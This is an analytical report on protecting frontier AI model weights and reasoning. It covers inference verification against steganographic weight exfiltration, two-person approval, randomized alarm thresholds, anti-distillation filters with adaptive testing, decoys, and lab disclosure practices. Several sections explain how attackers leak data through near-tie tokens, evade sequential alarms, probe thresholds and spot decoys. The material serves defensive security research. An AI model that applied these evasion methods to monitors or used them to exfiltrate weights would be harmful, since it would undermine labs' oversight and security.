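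In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed detecting data hidden in a model's answers by repeating the model's work. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, an uncompromised server should pick the same tokens. The lab therefore logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server checks a random sample. Checking an answer is several times faster than generating it, because a single pass over the finished text shows what the model would have picked at every position. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

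The repetition is never quite exact. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and when two tokens are nearly tied this can change which one wins. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens were open to such changes, and an attacker can hide data there. In a simplified model where a fraction p of positions allow q choices each, the leak is at most about

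p × log₂ q bits per token

An attacker who can choose between two tokens at 2% of positions can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the attacker could pick any token at every position.

In tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut what an attacker could leak through the largest model to under 0.5% of the data in its answers, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. For a 1,000 GB model that sends 1,000 GB of answers a day, this would allow at most 5 GB of leakage a day, so stealing the model would take 200 days instead of one. If the attacker compressed the model tenfold, it would take 20 days. However, these estimates assume that the attacker can use every answer the service sends, whereas accomplices normally receive only the answers to their own requests.

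Almost the whole scheme is public, including the code. The lab has to keep secret which answers it will check and the key behind the random numbers, because an attacker who could predict the sample would hide the weights in the other answers. These two secrets are good ones to depend on, since machines can generate them at random, keep them from people and replace them constantly. The scheme also needs accurate logs, a checking server that nobody has compromised, and no other way to get the weights out, such as encoding them in the timing of replies.

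#### From flagged tokens to an alarm

If a test wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000, then 250 answers of 500 tokens each will produce about 12 false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) raised an alarm at the first token that the 2025 test rated as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every honest series of answers. It also missed an attacker who did not know the seed, because that attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the test rated as suspicious rather than dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had let each lab decide how to combine flagged tokens, so this tested only one strict rule.

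Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence over whole answers. The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch larger than a set size and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight that depends only on earlier answers. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. The alarm goes off at 200, so in this example four answers in a row with such a mismatch would trigger it. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch. Honest answers do not raise the evidence on average, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the check runs. This guarantee holds only while prompts and software stay similar to those the lab used for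 calibration.

The method caught every simulated attacker without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers with the seed did better, because they could see where the near-ties were and deviate only there. On one model, such an attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. A server that picks its own tokens normally has the seed, so a lab should plan for an attacker who has it.

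If each token leaks 0.03 bits and takes up roughly four bytes of text, a service sending 1,000 GB of answers a day would take nearly three years to leak a 1,000 GB model. At the same rate, a 256-bit key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

A cap on outbound data doesn't protect secrets small enough to fit under it. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key, so a lab shouldn't exempt encrypted copies of the weights from its cap. Algorithmic insights are also exposed. At a rate of 1 GB a day, a 5-kilobyte description of a training method takes less than half a second to send.

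### Two-person approval

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. At SL3, RAND also recommends that two people approve every change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy of the weights.

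Suppose 20 people are able to copy the weights, which is RAND's limit for SL3, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year, independently of the others. If any of them can act alone, the chance that someone is in a position to steal the weights is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If two have to collude, it falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

and the two still have to find each other. A rule requiring three people would lower it to 0.1%.

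A foreign intelligence service will try to break the assumption of independence. Once it has recruited one approver, it will look for a second, and the first can point out colleagues with debts or grievances. If it recruits a second in three cases out of ten, the risk is 0.3 × 18%, or about 5.5%. That is more than three times the figure assuming independence but still well below the risk without the rule.

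The two approvers can also fail to be independent without conspiring. A manager may pressure a subordinate to approve, or one intruder may control both employees' laptops. An employee who approves requests without reading them adds no protection against a corrupt colleague. One person can also make a change alone if they can approve requests in anyone's name as an administrator or run a command that forces the change through, which is why RAND insists that there be no bypass.

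At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles access to the weights. This prevents an intruder who controls several employees' machines from proposing and approving a change while the real employees are asleep. RAND also calls for guards and locks that stop any two people from reaching the machines that hold the weights without further approval.

Anthropic's security standard in 2025 did not cover theft by insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights or could request it, or by states that targeted the company specifically. Two-person approval should still make theft harder for both groups.

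### Fewer people, programs and connections

Two-person approval works better when few people can make a request at all. Least access, which means giving people only the access their work requires, keeps that number small. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), proposes limiting how many people can access the weights on their own. It suggests building software interfaces through which researchers can do their normal work, and then hardening those interfaces against theft.

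Such interfaces are hard to design. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which looks harmless but could expose the whole model if someone called it a trillion times. A function that scores the model by any formula the researcher supplies can also reveal the weights. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, so a lab would have to replace or restrict those tools.

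For SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the lab limited access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces make it easier to limit access. They are also small enough for reviewers to examine thoroughly, so a lab benefits more from sharing their design with reviewers than it would from sharing a sprawling system's. Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers full knowledge of a lab's defenses against misuse, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than testers do.

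Approved-software lists apply the same idea to programs. A computer with such a list runs only the programs on it. Anthropic uses these lists on its employees' devices and says that, together with monitoring software, they block less sophisticated malware. A more capable attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program or slip malicious code into one of its updates. RAND therefore wants a thorough security review of each program at SL4, and doubts that popular machine learning software would pass, because it relies on so much other code. A lab can safely publish how its list works, but publishing the list itself would show attackers which programs to search for flaws.

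An isolated network has no connection to the outside world. At SL5, RAND would let data leave only on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. Attackers have often gotten malicious software into isolated networks, for instance on USB sticks, but getting a terabyte out is harder. A hidden radio signal carrying 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to send a terabyte, although it could send a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

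Isolation suits training and research better than it suits a product that customers use over the internet. For products, RAND suggests special hardware that stores the weights and runs the model but cannot output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no working version of this hardware. Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep serving customers at all. Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as a step toward isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

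### The small secrets that remain

A lab that published all these rules would still have to keep some details secret, such as who is approving requests today, when maintenance will take place, and which transfers are exempt from the cap. The exemptions are the most valuable to a thief. When a lab moves a model to a new data center, it has to let 1,000 GB through. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief who could use the same exemption would need about 13 minutes to copy the model, instead of 1,000 days under the cap.

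These facts resemble keys more than designs, because few people need them and they soon go out of date. A lab can reschedule maintenance in an afternoon but can't rebuild its network that fast. But the lab should treat an exemption that never expires as part of the design and assume that attackers know it, because people who learn of it will leave and the lab can't easily change it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it didn't list, and said that it was reducing their number. Even a temporary exemption shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. The lab can also encrypt the transfer, allow only one destination and require two people to open the connection.

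The names of the approvers are easy to guess from job titles, but the lab can pick an approver at random for each request. A corrupt employee with one accomplice among 19 possible approvers then has about a 5% chance of getting the accomplice. By Shannon's measure, the random choice has only about 4 bits of entropy, which is far too little for a cipher key, but it is useful here because every failed attempt puts the request in front of an honest colleague.

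### What a state gains from a public diagram

The natural objection to publishing the diagram is that a hostile state could use it to decide where to concentrate its effort. The state would learn that it needs two recruits, that it should look for exemptions to the cap, and that a key is easier to smuggle out than the weights. It would also waste less time on attacks that would fail.

The value of keeping the diagram secret depends on how uneven the defenses are. Suppose a lab has five ways in, one that takes a month to exploit and four that take two years each, and a state needs a month to assess each one. A state with the diagram can go straight to the weak route, which it would otherwise take three months on average to find. Secrecy gains the lab those three months, while making the weak route as strong as the others would gain it nearly two years. If all five were equally strong, the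 diagram would not help the state decide where to concentrate.

A three-month delay may still be useful, particularly if the state risks detection while it searches. The lab can keep that advantage and still publish a good deal, because outsiders can judge a two-person rule or a minimum copying time without knowing which product runs the approval system or where its servers are. The lab should not expect the advantage to last, since a former employee can draw the diagram from memory.

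## Alarms, misuse filters and decoys

A cap on outbound data applies to everyone, so a thief gains little by knowing about it. An alarm has to react to an intruder and ignore a legitimate user, even when both use the same kind of account and open the same files. No key distinguishes the two, so the lab has to judge by behavior, and an intruder who knows how it judges can adjust. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for alarms, misuse filters and decoys.

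### Thresholds that the attacker knows

Most alarms of this kind score behavior and go off when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also flags more honest people. An attacker who knows both how the score is calculated and the threshold can work out how much he can do without setting off the alarm.

Suppose a lab's alarm goes off when an account opens 100 internal documents in a day. A thief who knows the rule and wants 10,000 documents can open 99 a day and have them all in 102 days without setting it off.

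Now suppose that every morning the system draws a new threshold for each account at random from the whole numbers 51 to 150. The lab publishes the range but not the draws. A thief who keeps taking 99 documents a day now has a 49% chance of setting off the alarm each day, and an 87% chance of doing so within three days. The most he can take without risk is 50 a day, and at that rate he needs 200 days. Taking 51 a day would save him only three days and give him an 86% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁶) of setting off the alarm at some point.

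The lab could also limit him to 50 documents a day with a fixed alarm threshold of 51, but the alarm would flag honest staff too. If 40 honest employees each open 70 documents on a typical day, five open 120, and everyone else opens 50 or fewer, it would flag 45 of them that day.

| Threshold | False alarms a day | Most a thief can take daily without risk | Days to take 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
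| Fixed at 100 | 5 | 99 | 102 |
| Fixed at 51 | 45 | 50 | 200 |
| Random, from 51 to 150 | 11.5 | 50 | 200 |

Choosing the day's number at random makes that part of the rule a key. The score and the range are part of the design, which former employees will remember. A machine picks the number, no person needs to see it, and it expires at midnight, so an administrator who leaks it helps the thief only for that day. The number has fewer than 7 bits of entropy, but a wrong guess can expose the thief, as it can with a randomly chosen approver.

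Drawing the threshold at random works only if wrong guesses are penalized. An employee who triggers an internal alarm may hear nothing until security staff arrive, but someone who sends a request to a public filter knows at once if it is refused. If the refusal carries no penalty, the sender has safely learned something about the threshold, even if the lab draws it at random. Randomization also can't fix a bad score, because if the number of documents is the wrong thing to count, every threshold in the range is wrong.

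### Filters against misuse and distillation

A misuse filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that scores requests or answers for signs of something the lab forbids, such as help with a biological weapon. Labs also use classifiers against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. Labs object when competitors distill the labs' models without permission, often through networks of fraudulent accounts, because the competitor gets much of the capability without the cost of developing it and may release the copy without comparable safeguards.

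In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had been running since at least the first week of July. The operators were after the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI withholds from users. They used the model itself and did not break any encryption or get into a database. Strong keys don't stop a customer who is entitled to send requests, so the lab has to tell from the requests what the customer is doing.

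#### What Anthropic measured

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The claim is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which the company put at "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

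Xu (许), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese summary of Anthropic's announcement, describes three layers of defense. Anthropic ties protected reasoning more closely to the conversation and the customer it came from. A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its filters block, provided the filter's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The charge and the limits penalize wrong guesses, which a public filter would not otherwise do. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

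Anthropic disclosed a good deal about the method, but Xu's summary contains no thresholds and no list of the signals the company uses to identify distillers' accounts. That omission is sensible, but it makes the headline figure hard to check. The figure includes only the extraction that Anthropic recognizes, so it would fall if distillers gave up or if some of them got better at looking like ordinary customers. Anthropic probably has evidence that would help distinguish these cases, such as how well its defenses work against its own testers, but an outsider can't distinguish them from the percentage alone.

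The figure also concerns only reasoning tokens, and distillers can learn from other material, such as summaries of the reasoning. In Anthropic's own evaluation, according to Xu, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, or 8.6 points lower. How much of that 71.8% came from Claude depends on the model's score before the training. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, also found that models could learn something useful from the summaries commercial systems show, and concluded that summaries alone shouldn't be assumed to remove the risk.

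A tenfold or hundredfold cut is still useful. To get the same amount of reasoning as before, a distiller needs ten to a hundred times as many accounts or as much time, and each additional account gives Anthropic another chance to notice the campaign.

#### A benchmark in place of traffic

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports progress on a different measure, which is how often OpenAI's own testers extracted protected reasoning when they attacked its models. Their success rate fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

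This number doesn't depend on spotting distillers in real traffic, but it covers only attacks that OpenAI's testers thought of. The filter also needs a second defense behind it, because blocking single requests and monitoring accounts are much stronger together than either is alone. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, someone who could make 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI closed the account after 20 failures, the chance would be about 4% per account.

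O'Shei objects to the whole approach. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. This is a real drawback for customers who have done nothing suspicious, and so are false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at extraction, and a filter catches it but also blocks 0.1% of honest requests. Out of 10,000 requests, the filter blocks about 11, and ten of those are honest. The customers who sent them may still have to pay for them, and can't see the rule that blocked them.

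### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Researchers in machine-learning security expect anyone who proposes a defense to test it against an adaptive attacker. They adopted this norm after designers repeatedly reported success against a fixed attack and somebody else later broke the defense with an attack built for it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) lists the fields where this happened: defenses against images altered to fool a classifier, alterations meant to protect artists' work from imitation, and defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions in language models.

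A fixed test is misleading because the designer chooses both the defense and the attack. It shows only that the defense stops the attack the designer had in mind, whereas a real attacker can study the defense, or at least its effects, before choosing an attack. Adaptive testing applies Kerckhoffs's assumption to defenses that have no key. A good cipher stays just as strong when the enemy knows its design, but a filter usually gets weaker, and an adaptive test measures how much protection is left. The lab can run this test privately by giving its testers the details of the defense.

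Recent tests of published defenses against distillation found that many protect considerably less against an adaptive attacker than their designers' evaluations suggested. In experiments on mathematics problems, Allouah and colleagues found that the copying model's accuracy was roughly 50% higher when the copier adapted, so a copy that would otherwise have scored 40% would score about 60%.

They derived both sides' best moves from a game. The lab wants its answers to stay close to what its model would normally write, and to be of little use for training a copy. If v measures how much an answer y would help a copier, the lab's best reply to the question x is to change the probability of each answer to

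new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λv)

where λ is larger the more quality the lab is willing to sacrifice. With λ = 1, an answer with v = 0.7 becomes about half as likely relative to one with v = 0. The difficulty is that the answers that teach a copier most are often the ones that explain most to a customer. No setting of λ removes that conflict, and the copier gets to respond to whatever the lab releases.

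Adaptive testing also changes which defense seems worth the computing power it uses. On one set of problems, the best existing method took 2.9 times as long to generate answers as the undefended model, and a simpler one that Allouah and colleagues designed took about 1.6 times as long. The slower method looks clearly more robust against a copier who doesn't adapt, but its advantage shrinks a great deal against one who does. A lab that relied on the usual non-adaptive test might use nearly twice the computing power for protection that it mostly wouldn't get.

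Libon and colleagues examined the same method, antidistillation sampling, which steers a model toward wording that is bad for training a copy. At the settings they studied, it lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original model's by about 20%. They then let the attacker do a little more than the method's designers had assumed. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the defense and sent no additional requests did significantly better than the published results. Keeping the method secret would not have prevented this, and only a tougher test would have revealed the weakness.

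*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that a defense that rewrites a model's reasoning before users see it held up against adaptive copiers. For example, a training method that gives more weight to the informative steps made the copy worse. These results are encouraging, but the defense's designers chose the attacks, and other attacks may still defeat it. Allouah and colleagues also found that rewriting can significantly lower the quality of the reasoning, so customers may again get a worse product.

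The meaning of a test result depends on the attacker assumed in the test, so Libon and colleagues want every claim to specify how many requests the attacker can send, how many different prompts he has, and what the interface lets him send and receive. They worry that policymakers and lawyers will otherwise mistake a weak defense for a strong one, and that a defense that overstates its protection may do more harm than having no defense, by crowding out better ones.

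### Decoys

Decoys avoid much of the trouble of setting alarm thresholds. No legitimate user has a reason to open a fake file or log in to a fake machine, so the lab can treat any contact as suspicious. False alarms are rare, though an employee may still trigger one by accident. Decoys depend on deception, however, so they may fail against an attacker who expects them.

#### The Tularosa experiment

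The Tularosa study tested this on professionals. Its organizers hired 139 red-teamers, who attack clients' networks to find weaknesses, and gave each a day to explore an identical simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the results for 123 of them.

The network had 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux. For some participants, the organizers added 50 decoys, which looked much like real machines in a network scan, but every attempt to break into one failed. The organizers also told some participants that there might be deception on the network. This made four groups, which got decoys, a warning, both or neither.

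| | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins they reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected uses of EternalBlue on real machines, on average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Alerts from decoys, on average | none possible | none possible | 12,090 | 19,668 |

The organizers had deliberately left several machines vulnerable to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. The decoys hindered the participants. In the groups that had them, 52% of the commands that included a target's address were aimed at a decoy, and every participant set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. Six people in these groups showed signs of having taken valuable files, compared with 13 in the groups without decoys, a difference that just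 missed statistical significance.

The decoys still worked on people who had been warned. On several measures, the people who faced decoys and had a warning did worst. They aimed one common attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for the people without a warning. They also touched their first decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning led them to look for the trick. One participant wrote that he had probably wasted a lot of time doing so. He was the only one who correctly identified any decoys, but he also mistook several real machines for decoys.

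People who weren't warned about deception tended to blame themselves or their tools when a break-in failed, and kept trying. Those who believed deception was in use could blame that instead, but the belief made them doubt what they saw. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that they were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated.

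#### How far to trust the result

One result points the other way. Of the 30 people with decoys but no warning, 22 tried to log in to a decoy at least once, compared with 11 of the 30 who had both. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned group made less progress. It could also mean that the warning made some people more careful about logging in. A lab that reacted only to attempted logins would have caught fewer of the warned people, while one that reacted to any contact with a decoy would have caught them sooner.

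The alert counts are less reliable than they look. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes Ferguson-Walter's thesis on the same experiment as finding significantly more scan, probe and touch alerts in the group with decoys and no warning. In the 2021 paper, that group had more probe alerts but fewer scan and touch alerts. The quoted passage doesn't name the comparison group, so the two results may be compatible. Still, the evidence that warned attackers got less done on real machines is a better reason to believe the main finding. A later dissertation, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, supports that finding and suggests that the effect lasts, but it uses network traffic from the same participants, so it isn't an independent replication.

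A day in a laboratory is also not much like an attack on an AI lab. More than half the participants said that their usual assignments took a week or longer. They faced no risk of arrest, and nobody was defending the network. A foreign intelligence service could have several people compare machines for months. However, the decoys were about the simplest kind on sale, and better ones respond to a break-in as a real machine would. In an earlier controlled experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (2020), deception on the machines themselves stopped participants from completing a specific theft of data.

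#### Whether there are decoys, and which they are

The participants learned that there might be deception, but not which machines were fake, how many there were, or how to recognize one. The experiment is therefore evidence only about hiding whether a lab uses decoys at all, which turns out to help little. Most competent attackers would assume decoys anyway, since RAND's public report recommends them from SL3 upward.

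On this evidence, a lab can't save money by announcing decoys it doesn't have. Warning people about decoys when there were none had no statistically significant effect, although some of those people blamed their failures on decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy for the warning to work. A real network is full of old mistakes and odd settings that a nervous intruder could take for a trap.

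The list of decoys does need to be secret, because an attacker who has it can avoid every one. With 50 decoys among 100 machines, there are about 10²⁹ possible lists, or 96 bits. That overstates the protection, since the attacker needs to find only a few real machines and has even odds with each guess. Even so, if he can't tell real machines from decoys, the chance that he touches five machines without hitting a decoy is under 3%. The lab can also replace the list easily by moving the decoys to new addresses overnight, and few people have to know where they are.

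For weights, the same arithmetic favors the lab for longer. Suppose a lab stores nine fake weight files beside the real one and caps outbound data so that each file takes 100 days to copy. A thief who can't tell them apart must copy five and a half files on average to get the real one, which takes 550 days. He is also very likely to open a fake along the way, which should set off an alarm.

Decoys fail if they share a trait that gives them away. If they all answer a little too quickly, or the fake files are never updated, someone who has seen only a few may notice this design flaw and recognize the rest, even after the lab moves them. The lab's best protection is to have skilled testers try to pick out the fakes, knowing exactly how the lab makes them but not where it has put them.

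### What a secret rule costs

Keeping an alarm's rule secret helps for a while, because attackers have to experiment to work it out. But secrecy also hides the rule from people who could point out its weaknesses, such as customers whom the filter repeatedly blocks without good reason and researchers at other labs who have seen the same rule fail.

The balance between secrecy and publication depends on how many attackers know the rule anyway. Suppose a secret rule catches 90% of the attackers who don't know it and 10% of those who do, and that improvements by outside reviewers would raise the second figure to 50%. If the lab publishes everything, every attacker knows the rule, so it catches 50% of them.

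| | Caught if 80% of attackers don't know the rule | Caught if 20% of attackers don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, without outside review | 74% | 26% |
| Published in full, after review | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewed, with the details withheld | 82% | 58% |

Secrecy works better than publication against amateurs, who mostly don't know the rule, but worse against states, which can pay for months of experiments or recruit an employee. Reviewing the rule while withholding the details works better than either, because the lab improves the rule and keeps its advantage over people who are still guessing. The numbers are invented, and the bottom row is a little optimistic, since an attacker who knows the general method guesses better than one who knows nothing.

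Leaks show which secret defenses depended on secrecy alone. According to Libon and colleagues, the leaked source code of Claude Code exposed two defenses against distillation. Anthropic's system had been quietly adding descriptions of made-up tools to Claude's instructions and replacing some of Claude's reasoning with summaries. Made-up tools can mislead a copier only until he learns they are fake, whereas summaries still work once he knows about them because he still doesn't have the full text.

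A lab can therefore publish its method and test results but withhold its thresholds and current indicators. Indicators are signs of a campaign under way, such as the accounts and payment details its operators share. They are useful only for weeks, and publishing them shows the operators what to change, whereas the method lasts for years and will become known anyway. Labs already do part of this. Xu reports that Anthropic described its defenses to show other developers that good ones are possible, because distillers who meet resistance at one company can move to a less protected one. *Anthropic's Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes patterns of misuse in the hope that other developers will recognize them on their own systems. Labs can share current indicators with those developers privately.

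Test results need more detail than they usually get. Outsiders could learn much more from a fall from 54.0% to 0.2% if the lab also gave the three-part description of the attacker that Libon and colleagues ask for, and said whether the testers had the design. Customers need the false alarm rate, preferably from somebody other than the lab, because false alarms affect them directly. Results for each type of attack are riskier to publish, because a table showing that a filter stops nine types and misses the tenth would show attackers which one to use. The lab can publish the overall rate immediately and the breakdown once it has fixed the gap, as it would with any other flaw under coordinated disclosure.

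## What labs publish, show to auditors and keep secret

A lab can publish a fact about its defenses, tell nobody, or tell only a limited group, such as testers it pays, auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement, or a government. A larger audience is more likely to catch a mistake but also more likely to include an attacker or someone who will leak the fact to one.

| Audience | What these people can do | Main drawback |
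|---|---|---|
| The public | Compare labs, spot errors and hold a lab to its promises | Attackers read the same material |
| Paid testers | Attack the system with the plans in hand | The lab decides what happens to their findings |
| Auditors under confidentiality | Tell the public whether they agree with the lab, without the details | They depend on the lab for access and often for their fee |
| A government | Compare several labs' secrets and order changes | It may leak, or keep its conclusions to itself |
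| Nobody outside the lab | Nothing | Mistakes that the staff miss remain |

### Lessons from computer security

People in computer security have faced this choice for decades. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) collect the lessons and apply them to openness about AI. They share the usual objections to relying on secrecy but don't ask owners to publish every detail. Much of their advice is about what to disclose and to whom.

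Hall and colleagues want developers to state what a system does not protect against. A threat model sets out what a system guarantees, against which attackers and under what conditions, and which threats it leaves uncovered. They would like the list of uncovered threats to be complete enough that anyone can look up whether the system covers a given threat. Users can then plan for the remaining failures, or avoid the system where those failures would matter most. Stating assumptions also helps when one turns out to be wrong. After cryptographers broke a key exchange method called SIDH, people could tell at once that SIKE, a leading candidate for a post-quantum standard which depended on it, was broken too.

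Hall and colleagues also describe broad support for coordinated disclosure that ends with some kind of publication. Companies that hire outside security auditors often promise in advance to publish the report. Otherwise, they could read each report first and publish only the favorable ones.

A third practice is for companies to use publicly reviewed cryptography inside systems whose overall design they keep secret. When NIST chooses a cryptographic standard, it requires a full public description of every candidate, and researchers try to break them. A lab that encrypts its weights with AES benefits from that review without publishing anything itself.

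Hall and colleagues describe several ways in which AI differs from ordinary software. A model's behavior depends on its training data, which may be private. If a model has memorized someone's personal records, it is unclear whether whoever discovers this should tell the developer, the data's owner, the person concerned or all of them. A developer who publishes the measure a system optimizes may make the system less useful, because people will game the measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this last problem in security research, though an alarm's threshold seems fairly close.

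The paper is about openness in AI generally. Disclosing a flaw too early is unusually harmful when the flaw is in the defense of model weights, because a later fix doesn't recover a stolen copy.

### What the labs have published

A security document can describe a lab's goals (which attackers it wants to stop), designs, test results, or known gaps. Labs have shared goals and designs more freely than test results and known gaps.

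In June 2024, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which outlined the design of the systems the company used to train its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An internal service gave employees temporary permissions, and access to sensitive resources such as weights could require approval from several people. OpenAI also had outsiders attack the systems, but the article didn't include the results. Readers could have learned little from the article about the company's security as a whole, as the Hacktron break-in showed two years later. The break-in didn't test the defenses around the weights, so it doesn't show that the 2024 design was bad.

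Anthropic has published more, including more that is unflattering. In October 2024, it listed its planned controls, such as decoys with fake model weights, on the public page where it records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers. Its risk report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages. According to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company treats sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws as out of scope for its defenses. Anthropic adds that no developer of the most advanced models can currently stop such attackers.

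The August report names ten controls on weight security, including the cap on outbound data, two-person approval, and a rule that administrators of Anthropic's cloud systems must log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify the six. Hiding which six protects very little, because there are only 210 ways to choose six controls from ten (less than 8 bits), and an attacker who picks one control at random has a 60% chance of finding one with a caveat. The content of the caveats matters far more, and without it a reader can't tell whether they are trivial exceptions or large holes.

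The report also describes failures that Anthropic has since dealt with. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for its data vendors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It now rates the risk in that period higher than it reported at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls it unusual for a safety report to correct an earlier one.

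Another incident in the report is probably the Mythos break-in that Bloomberg described in April. According to Anthropic, contractors exploited a flaw in a vendor's data collection platform to get a key to several models, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it the same day. Anthropic's account came four months later and is much more useful to other labs than its first statement, because it identifies the kind of system that failed.

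Google DeepMind has mostly published goals. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework match dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels and recommend security around SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. They don't describe how the company would reach that level or how close it is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also calls for security roughly in line with SL4 for such models, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to research protection against the best-resourced attackers, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

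The published work toward an SL5 standard consists of RAND's list of measures and the questions that Thiergart's task force is trying to answer. Publishing this work carries little risk because nobody has built an SL5 data center for an attacker to study. Publication also helps chip makers and construction firms, which need to know years ahead what to build.

| Publication | Goals | Design | Test results | Known gaps |
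|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 article | In general terms | Yes, in outline | No | No |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | Yes, including attackers out of scope | Ten controls named | Some, on the monitoring of its models | Yes, partly redacted |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, by capability | No | No | No |
| Work toward SL5 | Yes | Yes, for systems that don't exist yet | None possible yet | Open research questions |

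The most informative thing a lab could add is the result of an attack on its weight storage by testers who had the system's plans, including how many took part, how long they had, and how far they got.

### The SL3 ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could do much more and the government should require it.

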